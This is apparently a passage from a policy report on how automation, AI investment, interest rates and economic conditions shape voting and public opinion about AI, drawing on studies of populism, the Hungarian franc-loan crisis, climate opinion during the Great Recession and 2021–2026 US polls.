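The evidence on automation is less encouraging. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 rounds of an international survey with data on how governments had supported workers, such as by offering early retirement, expanding public services and protecting existing jobs. People exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Differences in government support had little effect on either tendency. Where spending and labour regulation did matter, they were associated with more voting for both the left and right-wing populists among exposed people.

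Governments tend to spend more on welfare where people have lost more, and Gingrich compared a limited number of countries with different parties and voting systems. With 5% of the vote, a populist party can enter parliament in some countries but win no seats in others. The comparison therefore does not show that welfare spending drives people to the populist right. Still, if generous benefits reliably kept people who lose out to automation from supporting the populist right, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

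One explanation is that benefits replace lost pay but not lost status. IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* summarises Gingrich's argument that material loss moves people to the left, while loss of status moves them to the populist right. IFOW, a British institute that studies work, concludes that governments should create new economic winners rather than only compensate the losers. The reaction of Britain's disabled claimants is consistent with this explanation, since they seem to have been offended by how the state treated them. However, Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?* notes that loss of status alone did not explain the effects that Anelli and colleagues found, and that wages and secure contracts also seem to change how automation affects politics. A secure contract provides both income and status, so a worker who keeps one has less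 to resent.

Timing may explain more of the difference. Margalit, Kim and Pelc, and Balcazar and Lee all studied help for people who had recently lost a job for a known reason. Gingrich measured a country's general arrangements, which voters may have lived with for decades. Fetzer studied the sudden removal of benefits that people already had. Unsurprisingly, sudden cuts change votes while familiar benefits don't, so estimates of the harm from cuts can't be used to predict the gain from new spending.

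The aid also doesn't reach most of the people who are upset. Neighbours who have lost no pay may change their votes too, but no adjustment programme pays them. Some onlookers resent the payments, as Stantcheva noted of the Great Recession. Compensation could therefore help laid-off workers as intended without visibly changing how their town votes.

### Compensating people displaced by AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that the government might take about 3% of the revenue that companies earn from their AI models and redistribute it, which he called a "token tax". In October 2025, Anthropic included trade-adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI in a list of possible policies. A government could combine the two by using the tax to fund the assistance.

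The trade programme is a poor model in one respect, because it required someone to establish why a job had disappeared. An investigator can ask a furniture maker's customers whether they now buy from China. It is much harder to show that a bank cut 40 clerical posts because of software rather than high interest rates, and the bank may not want to disclose the reason. People who were never hired because of AI would have no lost job on which to base a petition.

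More generous ordinary unemployment insurance would avoid the argument over what caused a layoff and pay sooner. A worker on $50,000 who waited 153 days for a decision would lose about $21,000 in wages before she received any special help, though she might draw ordinary benefits while she waited. But general benefits leave out new graduates, who usually haven't worked long enough to qualify. Because these benefits aren't labeled as a response to AI, workers would also be less likely to see them as their share of the gains from AI, and AI companies would probably benefit less politically.

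Amodei's tax would raise $3 billion on every $100 billion of revenue, enough to give $20,000 each to 150,000 people. That would help a moderate number of displaced workers, but not several million. A levy on AI companies might be easier to pass than a general tax rise, which Alesina and colleagues found very politically damaging to governments. VoxEU suggests that voters may welcome taxes on companies if the spending benefits them. The levy would also keep the scheme out of the annual fight over a budget in which interest on government debt takes a growing share. But AI revenue may not rise when more people need help. If AI companies' sales collapsed in a financial crash, the fund would shrink just as other employers were laying people off.

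Companies may hope that compensation will reduce the demand for regulation, and there is some reason to expect this for workplace AI. If aid can substitute for tariffs, as Kim and Pelc's results suggest, prompt help might persuade some unions to accept software they would otherwise try to block. Compensation would do less to satisfy an illustrator who wants her profession back, since people value work for more than the pay. It would not address residents' objections to a data centre's electricity use, or calls for the government to test AI models because they might be dangerous.

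## Interest rates, debt and inflation

When interest rates rise, a government spends more on interest and has less left for everything else, which can lead to the kind of benefit cuts that pushed some British voters towards UKIP. Higher rates also make mortgages more expensive for households and data centres more expensive for AI companies. Central banks usually raise rates to slow inflation, which itself cuts the buying power of pay. All of this affects people whose jobs are safe, so it could help explain why AI is unpopular in a country with low unemployment.

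### Mortgages and Hungarian debtors

A mortgage lender could buy government bonds instead, so mortgage rates tend to follow the long-term rate on government debt and stay somewhat above it. On 3 December 2026 the ten-year US government rate was 5.09%, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Slightly Weaker But Broadly Sideways*. The average 30-year mortgage rate was 7.21%, as the journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported in *Mortgage rates hold at 7.21% as Fed decision looms next week*. The monthly payment on a loan of L over n months, at a monthly interest rate of i, is

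L × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n).

The monthly payment on a $500,000, 30-year mortgage is about $3,000 at 6%, roughly the rate before the Iran war began in 2026, and about $3,400 at 7.21%. In early October, when the rate was almost 7.3%, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) put the increase at $431 a month in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*

When interest rates rise, most American homeowners' mortgage payments stay the same because their rate is fixed for the whole loan. The rise affects people who are buying a first home, moving, or borrowing for a car or on a credit card. In Britain and Canada, fixed rates commonly last two to five years, so a rise reaches most mortgage holders within a few years. The same increase could therefore anger more voters there than in the United States.

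Hungary provides good evidence that a sudden increase in debt changes votes. Before 2008, many Hungarian families borrowed in foreign currencies, mostly Swiss francs, because interest rates were lower than on forint loans. When the forint fell sharply, borrowers who earned forints owed far more than they had expected. Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, compared places where these loans were common with places where they were rare. An earlier version, *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Political Extremism* (2019), reported that when debt unexpectedly rose by 10% of income, the vote share of the far-right party Jobbik rose by 3 percentage points. Foreign-currency debt explained about a fifth of the far right's overall rise, or roughly 3 points, since Jobbik and its allies won about 2% of the vote in 2006 and Jobbik won about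 17% in 2010.

The comparison is fairly convincing because families could not have foreseen how far the forint would fall, although they chose to borrow in francs, so places with many such loans may have differed in other ways. Gyöngyösi and Verner think much of the effect came from a fight over who should bear the losses. Jobbik wanted the banks to pay, and many debtors seem to have voted for it for that reason. An American who can't afford a house at 7.21% has a weaker grievance, because her existing debts have not grown and no party is offering to make a particular lender compensate her.

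Debt crises also seem to have larger political effects than ordinary recessions. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a banking crisis, the far right's vote share rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. They found no comparable rise after ordinary recessions or after severe slumps without a banking crisis. The correlation can't show exactly why, but one plausible reason is that people blame somebody for a banking crisis, particularly if the government rescues the banks, whereas a recession can look like bad luck. A wave of defaults on the AI build-out's debts could therefore start the cycle of anger and regulation that Coffee describes.

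### Inflation when jobs are plentiful

Inflation raises prices for everyone, while a recession puts only a minority of workers out of work. Even during a boom, a nurse with a secure job can become steadily worse off if her pay rises more slowly than prices, as average American pay did in the year to November 2026.

For *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024), Stantcheva surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that their main complaint was that pay did not keep up with prices. Many thought employers could have raised pay but preferred to keep the profits. Few saw any connection between inflation and low unemployment. They also tended to credit their pay rises to their own work rather than to inflation, so even workers whose pay had kept pace could feel that rising prices had taken something they had earned.

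If that is how people think, a government can't expect much gratitude for an AI boom that creates jobs and pushes up prices, because voters will notice the prices and may not credit the boom with the jobs. An employee who believes her firm could afford a larger pay rise may also resent its spending on AI. Stantcheva did not ask about AI, so this is a guess.

In *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024) studied 365 elections held in 18 rich countries since 1948. When inflation was 10 percentage points higher than expected, the vote share of extremist, anti-system and populist parties rose by about 15%. The effect was strongest when pay fell behind prices. In 2026, US inflation of 3.8% is nearly 2 points above the Federal Reserve's target. If the effect is proportional, a surprise of that size would raise such a party's vote by only about 3%, for example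 from 10% to 10.3%. American voters may be reacting to all the price rises since 2021, but this calculation counts only the latest year's.

### Government debt and compensation

If a government's debt equals a year's GDP, refinancing all of it at rates one percentage point higher adds 1% of GDP to its annual interest bill. The cost builds up gradually because the government replaces bonds only as they mature. If a fifth of the debt matured each year, the extra cost would be 0.2% of GDP in the first year and would reach the full 1% in the fifth.

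In the United States in 2026, 1% of GDP is about $340 billion, enough to pay 17 million people $20,000 each. The 3% levy that Dario Amodei suggested would raise that much only if AI revenue exceeded $11 trillion a year. So a moderate rise in interest rates, if it lasts, can use up far more money than anyone has proposed to spend on workers displaced by AI.

Whether the debt then grows out of control depends on how the interest rate compares with growth. Approximately,

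yearly change in debt ÷ GDP = (r − g) × (debt ÷ GDP) + (deficit before interest ÷ GDP),

where r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth of GDP in cash terms, including inflation. If r is 5%, g is 4% and debt equals a year's GDP, the debt grows by 1% of GDP a year even when taxes cover all other spending. In a conversation that Krugman published as *Jared Bernstein on Debt*, Bernstein, formerly President Joe Biden's chief economic adviser, said that the threat of a debt spiral appears as soon as r is bigger than g. For many years it was smaller, which was one reason he worried less about government debt.

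High rates could therefore lower the public's tolerance for AI disruption and raise the government's, because benefit cuts would probably anger voters while a shortage of money made the government more eager for AI investment. Because old bonds take years to mature, high rates in 2026 could force cuts around 2030, after AI has displaced more workers and when few voters will remember why the government is short of money.

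### Governments that could not loosen money

The 1930s offer a useful comparison because only some governments could fight the slump with looser money. A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. If it cut interest rates, investors moved their money abroad and its gold reserves shrank. Countries that left the gold standard could cut rates and let their currencies fall.

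Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that countries that stayed on the gold standard used tariffs, import quotas and foreign exchange controls more than countries that left it. They interpret protectionism mostly as a second-best way to manage the economy for governments that had given up better tools, and only partly as the result of industry lobbying. According to the summary in NBER's *The Roots of Protectionism in the Great Depression* (2009), fewer countries would have restricted trade if more had used monetary policy against the slump.

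The comparison covers different countries in the same global slump, which makes it more informative than a comparison of good and bad years. But it doesn't isolate the effect of lower interest rates, because countries did not leave gold at random and leaving also weakened their currencies. A weaker currency makes imports more expensive and exports cheaper, so it gives domestic producers some of the protection a tariff would. Britain was an exception to the pattern because it left gold in September 1931 and still introduced a general tariff within months.

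When inflation is high, a central bank can't cut rates to create jobs without risking faster price rises. Euro area members can't set their own rates at all. If AI caused large job losses in such conditions, governments would have fewer ways to help, and restrictions might look more attractive. The 1930s suggest that governments would choose tariffs before limits on machines, unless AI were plainly causing most of the unemployment.

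### Does the AI build-out raise interest rates?

AI spending might also be raising interest rates. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), Krugman wrote that companies had never spent so much money to create so few jobs, and that this spending was "playing a major role in soaring interest rates". *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimated that the boom would require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year and a larger share than the railways took. Krugman cited this estimate only to show the size of the boom, so his claim about interest rates rests on his own argument.

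His argument depends on the economy being near full employment. When many people and factories are idle, extra investment can put them to work. Near full employment, an AI company that wants more steel, electricians and credit has to take them from somebody else, and interest rates rise until enough other borrowers give up their plans. Economists call this crowding out. Krugman (2026) argued in *AI Versus Everything Else* that crowding out did not happen in the technology boom of the 1990s because money from abroad paid for much of it.

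Some of the evidence supports Krugman. Five large technology companies sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). Warsh, the Federal Reserve chairman, said in September that competition for capital from such borrowing partly explained the rise in long-term rates. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) found that spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centres and power had fallen 13% in a year after allowing for costs, with factory construction down 22%. He also noted that the overall trade balance had barely changed, which fits Krugman's point that foreign money is not paying for this boom as it did in the 1990s.

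The fall in construction may have other causes, though. Krugman himself credits the Biden administration's support for clean energy with much of the earlier rise in business construction, so the end of that support may explain some of the drop in factory building. The timing is also a problem, because Furman dates the surge in data centre spending to mid-2024, but mortgage rates jumped in 2026, after the Iran war began. Krugman responds that the war triggered the jump by changing what investors expected the Federal Reserve to do.

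Several other causes raised government borrowing costs in 2026. Warsh named the war and stronger growth. Roytburg reported that the investment firm PIMCO thought AI's effect was overstated and attributed most of the rise to the war and to investors' realisation that Warsh was willing to raise rates. She also noted that Warsh had left out the federal deficit, the explanation most bond investors give.

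Furman's *What If?* roughly compares the causes of higher interest rates by running the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy with and without the AI boom. In these simulations, the AI build-out and the rise in AI share prices together raised the Fed's short-term rate by about 0.35 percentage points. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 raised it by about 0.4 points by the middle of 2026. If the whole 0.35 points passed into mortgage rates, it would account for about $115 of the roughly $400 increase since before the war in the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan.

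That may be too low. Furman warns that the model tends to produce small effects and handles the financial system poorly, so it probably misses much of the competition for long-term loans that Warsh described. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas researchers De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) think that AI companies' long-term borrowing is already visible in bond prices. On this evidence AI is very likely one cause of high rates, but Krugman's view that it is the biggest remains a judgement. A few days before *One More Reason*, he wrote in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (Krugman, 2026) that economists he respected disagreed about the cause, and called AI investment his "best guess".

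### Why high rates barely slow AI companies

Krugman's *Warning* (2025) made what sounds like the opposite argument, that cuts in interest rates could not save AI companies if the boom turned out to be a bubble. Interest rates matter most for long-lived assets. If an asset earns the same amount every year, a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6% reduces the present value of 30 years of earnings by about 10%, but reduces the present value of five years of earnings by less than 3%. A house is like the 30-year asset, while an AI chip is closer to the five-year one because newer chips soon make it obsolete.

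Krugman's two claims are about different things. The first is that AI spending raises interest rates, and the second is that interest rates have little effect on AI spending. The second even strengthens the first. Suppose AI companies' demand for funds rises by A. For each percentage point that the rate goes up, AI companies cut their demand by a, other borrowers cut theirs by k, and savers supply s more. The rate then has to rise by

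A ÷ (a + k + s).

If A is 1% of GDP, and k and s add up to 1% of GDP, the rate rises by 1 point when a is zero and by 0.8 points when a is 0.25% of GDP. The less AI companies respond to higher rates, the more everyone else has to. Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, argued that to offset AI-related demand, the Federal Reserve would have to create near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*.

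The second claim may be less true than in 2025. Until late that year, AI companies paid for their investment mostly out of profits, which made them less dependent on lenders, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They now rely more on bonds, leases and loans from private funds.

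Even so, the direct cost of higher rates is small. Roytburg quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related borrowing worldwide will approach $570 billion in 2026. An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost about $5.7 billion a year, less than 1% of what those five companies alone plan to invest. Rates matter more for buildings and power supplies, which last longer than chips, and for smaller companies with weaker credit. The greater danger for the industry is that lenders lose confidence and stop lending, which could end the boom much faster than a gradual rise in rates.

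### From interest rates to opinions of AI

No known study links interest rates to attitudes towards AI. Krugman's title suggests that Americans hate AI partly because it doesn't benefit ordinary people, and he counts higher rates among its costs. He cites a poll in which only 28% wanted AI to move ahead at full speed, but the poll does not show that interest rates influenced the answers. For rates to affect attitudes, people would have to notice that borrowing has become more expensive and blame AI. A couple who can't get a mortgage probably blame the bank, the president or the Federal Reserve. The argument that chip purchases have raised interest rates is unfamiliar and hard to check, though politicians could make it popular.

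Simply comparing interest rates with opinion about AI would also mislead, because opinion may affect rates. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices and more* describes how this could happen. People who expect AI to make them richer save less, which pushes rates up, while people who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes rates down. High rates could then coincide with optimism about AI even if expensive mortgages were making people dislike it.

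Researchers could use British mortgages to get round this problem. Homeowners whose fixed rate runs out this month may face a large increase, while similar neighbours with two years left on theirs do not. Each family's date depends mostly on when it bought or remortgaged, years before AI companies began to borrow heavily. Researchers could ask both groups for their views on AI models, workplace AI and data centres, and whether they think AI affects the cost of borrowing. If only the people who blamed AI for higher rates became more hostile to it, the explanation people hear for high rates would matter as much as the rates.

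## Opinion polls on environmental rules in recessions and on AI in a boom

The United States has not had a recession since pollsters began asking Americans regularly about AI, so there is no record of how one changes their answers. The closest precedent is climate policy. Limits on carbon dioxide, like rules on AI, impose costs now to reduce harms that are uncertain and mostly in the future, and companies have fought them by warning of job losses. Pollsters asked Americans about climate change before, during and after the Great Recession.

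### Climate opinion in the Great Recession

In April 2008, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence the earth was warming. By October 2009, only 57% did, and unemployment had doubled to 10%. Kahn and Kotchen used three datasets to test whether the recession explained the change.

Their most careful test compared how often people in each state searched Google for "global warming" each week, from January 2004 to February 2010, with the state's unemployment rate. They allowed for each state's usual level of interest and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as Al Gore's Nobel Prize. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one point, searches for "global warming" fell by about 0.05 standard deviations and searches for "unemployment" rose by about 0.06. Even a five-point rise in unemployment would reduce searches for "global warming"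 by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The fall was larger in Democratic states. Kahn and Kotchen's estimate of the change in searches for each extra point of unemployment is

0.238 − 0.575 × K,

where K is the share of the state's vote that the Democrat John Kerry won in the 2004 presidential election. Where Kerry won 55%, searches fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, but where he won 41% they did not change. Kahn and Kotchen suggest that Republicans had less concern to lose.

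They also used two national surveys by the Yale Project on Climate Change, one of 2,189 adults in October 2008 and one of 1,001 adults around New Year 2010. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state, residents were 3.4 percentage points less likely to think global warming was happening. Support for government action also weakened. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the average view of regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant was about 3, and the entire rise in unemployment between the two surveys would have lowered it by about 0.2, leaving the typical respondent still somewhat supportive.

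The third source was a monthly California poll that asked 22,983 people in 2008 and 2009 to name the most important issue facing the state. Fewer than 2% chose the environment. Kahn and Kotchen calculated that a rise of about three percentage points in a county's unemployment rate would halve that share, from 1.4% to 0.7%, while the share choosing jobs would rise from 9.8% to 13.2%. The shares choosing immigration, education and health care fell as well, so worry about jobs seems to have displaced other worries too.

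The survey results have a serious weakness. When Kahn and Kotchen controlled for other nationwide changes between surveys, the effects of unemployment in both the national and the California surveys were no longer statistically significant. The average unemployment rate in the national surveys rose 3.6 points, from 6.3% to 9.9%. At the estimated 3.4-point fall in belief for each point of unemployment, that implies a fall of about 12 points, close to the whole decline that Pew recorded. But over the same period Barack Obama became president, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions, and the Tea Party formed, all of which may also have affected climate opinion. The Google result does allow for national events, but it measures curiosity, not support for a law.

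Proposition 23, on California's ballot in November 2010, would have suspended the state's climate law until unemployment fell to 5.5%. Unemployment was above 12%, but voters still rejected the measure by about 62% to 38%. The law's defenders spent far more on the campaign, which may have helped defeat it. Still, the vote suggests that a recession can make people worry less about an issue without making them willing to give up a rule they already have. If AI follows the same pattern, a recession would do more to delay new AI rules than to get existing ones repealed.

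### Unemployment or party leaders?

The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal agree with Kahn and Kotchen that the economy mattered. Scruggs argued that Americans had become more sceptical about climate change mainly because they were worried about the economy, according to UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*. Benegal and Scruggs (2016), in *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, report that concern about the environment has tended to fall as unemployment rose through several recessions and recoveries since the 1970s. This pattern is better evidence than a single slump, because an unrelated political event is unlikely to have coincided with every recession. They also find that people's own income or job matters less than the risk they see in the economy as a whole. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment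 and economic risk perceptions*, found that economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change.

Other researchers, who interviewed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 and matched them to records of local jobs and house prices, reached a different conclusion. People whose own finances or local economy had deteriorated were no more likely than others to stop believing in climate change or to give climate policy a lower priority. Those who stopped believing tended to have received different signals from politicians, which the researchers measured partly by the environmental voting record of each person's member of Congress and whether the member had joined the Tea Party caucus. Following the same people is a stronger method than comparing two separate samples, although about half of those first interviewed did not take part in 2011.

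The two sides may be measuring different things. The follow-up interviews compared people in places the recession hit hard with people in places it hit less hard. If a recession frightens everyone through the news, this comparison would miss that effect. Kahn and Kotchen show that from late 2008 newspapers and television ran far more stories about unemployment and fewer about global warming, so a national effect is plausible. Politicians may also have changed their message because of the recession. A Republican who called climate rules "job killers" in 2010 was repeating a party message that the slump had made more persuasive.

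Research on policy mood, the public's general preference for a more or less active government, weakly supports Kahn and Kotchen's finding. *The economy and policy mood* (Stevenson 2001) tested Durr's American result in 14 Western democracies between 1956 and 1989 and found that preferences moved left when economies grew and right when they shrank. This evidence is much broader than one country's four recessions, but it ends in 1989, and the American pattern no longer held when *How does the economy shape policy preferences?* extended the analysis. Policy mood also averages views on health care, welfare and other issues, and people can want less government in general but stricter rules for one industry.

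Recessions probably weaken support for costly environmental rules a little, but party leaders probably influence that support more. If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, AI's unpopularity in the fast-growing economy of 2026 would be less puzzling.

### What Americans say about AI

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew interviewed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Its question is about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", so the answers don't distinguish worry about scams from worry about human extinction.

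Other polls give a similar picture, but the numbers depend heavily on the wording. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults in February and March what effect AI would have on the United States over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. In the first poll 1% of people took neither side, and in the second 41% did. The two polls don't show that hostility grew by 15 points between March and October, since the same comparison would imply that enthusiasm grew by 25 points.

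Questions about speed have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought its pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. In that poll, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow. The share who said AI was moving too fast barely changed while economic growth picked up. But almost everyone in the September poll chose an answer. If we leave out the people who were unsure in February, that month's share was 63 ÷ 84, or 75%, and by that measure worry about AI's speed fell by 11 points. We can't tell from two polls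 with different answer options whether the boom had any effect.

Poll results also depend on the alternative that the pollster offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025. About 20% wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 80% preferred a careful approach to manage the risks. In the September 2026 poll that Krugman cited, 28% wanted AI to move at full speed. Support for speed may have grown, or the second question may have been less frightening.

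Questions about AI in general also hide differences in how people view its uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people are more favourable where they think AI helps a human expert, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. Yet nearly 40% of the studies asked about AI in general.

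*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a new poll that separates the economy from other subjects. Axios, a news outlet, and CivicScience, a polling company, surveyed more than 7,300 adults online between 1 and 26 October 2026 for an index of six measures. The overall score was 41.8 out of 100, on the negative side of the scale. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers exceeded positive ones by 30.4 points on whether it will create more jobs.

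This weakens the case that growth makes people more accepting of AI. More people expect AI to speed up growth than don't, yet they still dislike it on the other five measures, so its unpopularity in a boom is probably not due to people failing to realise that it contributes to growth. They seem to doubt that growth will bring them jobs. Stantcheva similarly found that reminding people of their gains from trade as consumers did not make them more supportive of it. The index is too new to show whether the gap between expectations for growth and for jobs widened as hiring slowed.

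Most of the organisations behind these polls have no obvious reason to make AI look bad. The Associated Press and NORC paid for AP-NORC's May 2026 poll (AP-NORC, 2026). Pew gets most of its money from a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and news organisations commissioned several of the others. News organisations do business with AI companies. The Associated Press, for example, agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI. But every poll found more hostility than enthusiasm, so any effect these interests had was too small to prevent that result. The wording of the questions seems to matter much more than who funds the poll.

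### AI opinion and the economy since 2021

Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest series. The table compares the answers with unemployment and with the rise in consumer prices over the previous year, using the official figures as first published. The 2023 poll ran from 31 July to 6 August, so its row gives the figures for July. The last row uses figures for November 2026, five months after the poll.

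| Date of poll | More concerned than excited about AI | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the change came in one 14-point jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Unemployment was the same at both dates and inflation had halved, so a worsening economy can't explain it. The more likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks before the December 2022 poll and which most Americans heard about over the following months. The apparent stability between 2021 and 2022 is also uncertain because, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question was worded differently, describing AI as computer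 programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures.

The table shows a strong correlation between concern about AI and inflation, but it is not good evidence that lower inflation makes people more concerned. Over the first five polls the correlation is about −0.98, on a scale from −1 (the two series move in exactly opposite directions) to 1 (they move exactly together). The correlation between concern and unemployment is about 0.04, which is close to zero. Inflation fell in the same months that ChatGPT became famous, and after that neither concern nor inflation changed much. The five polls therefore amount to two observations, one before ChatGPT and one after, and any two things that changed in early 2023 would appear closely related.

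We can conclude little from the near-zero correlation with unemployment either, because unemployment varied by only 0.7 points across these polls, compared with 3.6 points in Kahn and Kotchen's national surveys. If concern about AI responded to unemployment as strongly as belief in climate change appeared to, by 3.4 points for each point, the largest change in the table would shift concern by about 2.4 points. Two polls of this size each have a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 2.5 points, and we couldn't reliably detect a shift that small. We would need a recession, or many more polls, to see it.

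The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by one point. Slow hiring and news of more capable AI systems may have contributed, but two polls, both taken when unemployment was low, are not enough to tell which mattered more.

### Young and old, Democrats and Republicans

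The national average has been flat since 2023, but some age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority Pew had recorded in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. In the other two age groups, it changed by three points or less. Samples of a single age group are small, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too big to be chance.

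The young became more worried and the middle-aged less, which the exposure theory explains better than a single national growth rate can. A recession, or even a slow job market, is worst for people looking for a first job, and the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Berkowitz mentions an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Some may be wrong about the cause, but their belief still affects their opinion of AI.

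The change among people aged 50 to 64 is harder to explain. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, but the share mainly concerned about AI fell by nine points. Perhaps they expect younger people to lose the jobs, or perhaps they have got used to the technology. Use is rising. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Familiarity alone cannot win people over, though, because most under-30s use chatbots.

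Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views on AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In earlier years, under a Democratic president, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, Labow reports. In the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

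These are different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But Democrats and Republicans live in the same economy, so the simplest explanation for a gap that opens within 15 months is that people follow their leaders. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That gives Republicans who approve of Trump a reason to relax about AI and Democrats who disapprove of him a reason to worry. People also tend to rate the economy better when their own party holds the presidency. A poll might therefore show that people who think the economy is doing well are more tolerant of AI, when both answers reflect their party.

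About 80% of adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both. About half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer said so of competition with China. Most also wanted the government to give high priority to economic growth, so the public would like both safety and growth. Randomised surveys can make people trade one against the other, which ordinary polls don't do.

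### Comparing countries

The fastest-growing rich countries are not the most relaxed about AI, though we might expect them to be if growth made people tolerant of it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that Pew's 2025 international survey found less concern in many of the 24 other countries than in the United States. Those countries include Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose economies grew more slowly than America's that year. But comparing levels of concern is crude, because Koreans may always have been keener on new technology than Americans, and may still become less keen in a recession.

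In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) looked for what best predicts a person's view of AI. They used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor overall was general optimism about science and technology, which was also among the leading predictors in every country. Education, access to information, deference to experts and certain kinds of trust also mattered, but differently across countries.

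The researchers also sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. Whether someone is religious, secular, trusting or rebellious is therefore a poor predictor of whether they like AI. The set of countries most favourable to AI was religious and traditional, and was not especially optimistic about science.

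The finding about science is useful but partly circular, because someone who thinks technology improves life will usually think the same of AI. It also doesn't rule out an effect of the economy, since long periods of rising living standards could make people optimistic about technology. If so, the effect would appear over decades, as Friedman's theory suggests, and a single boom would do little. A survey taken once in each country can't test this.

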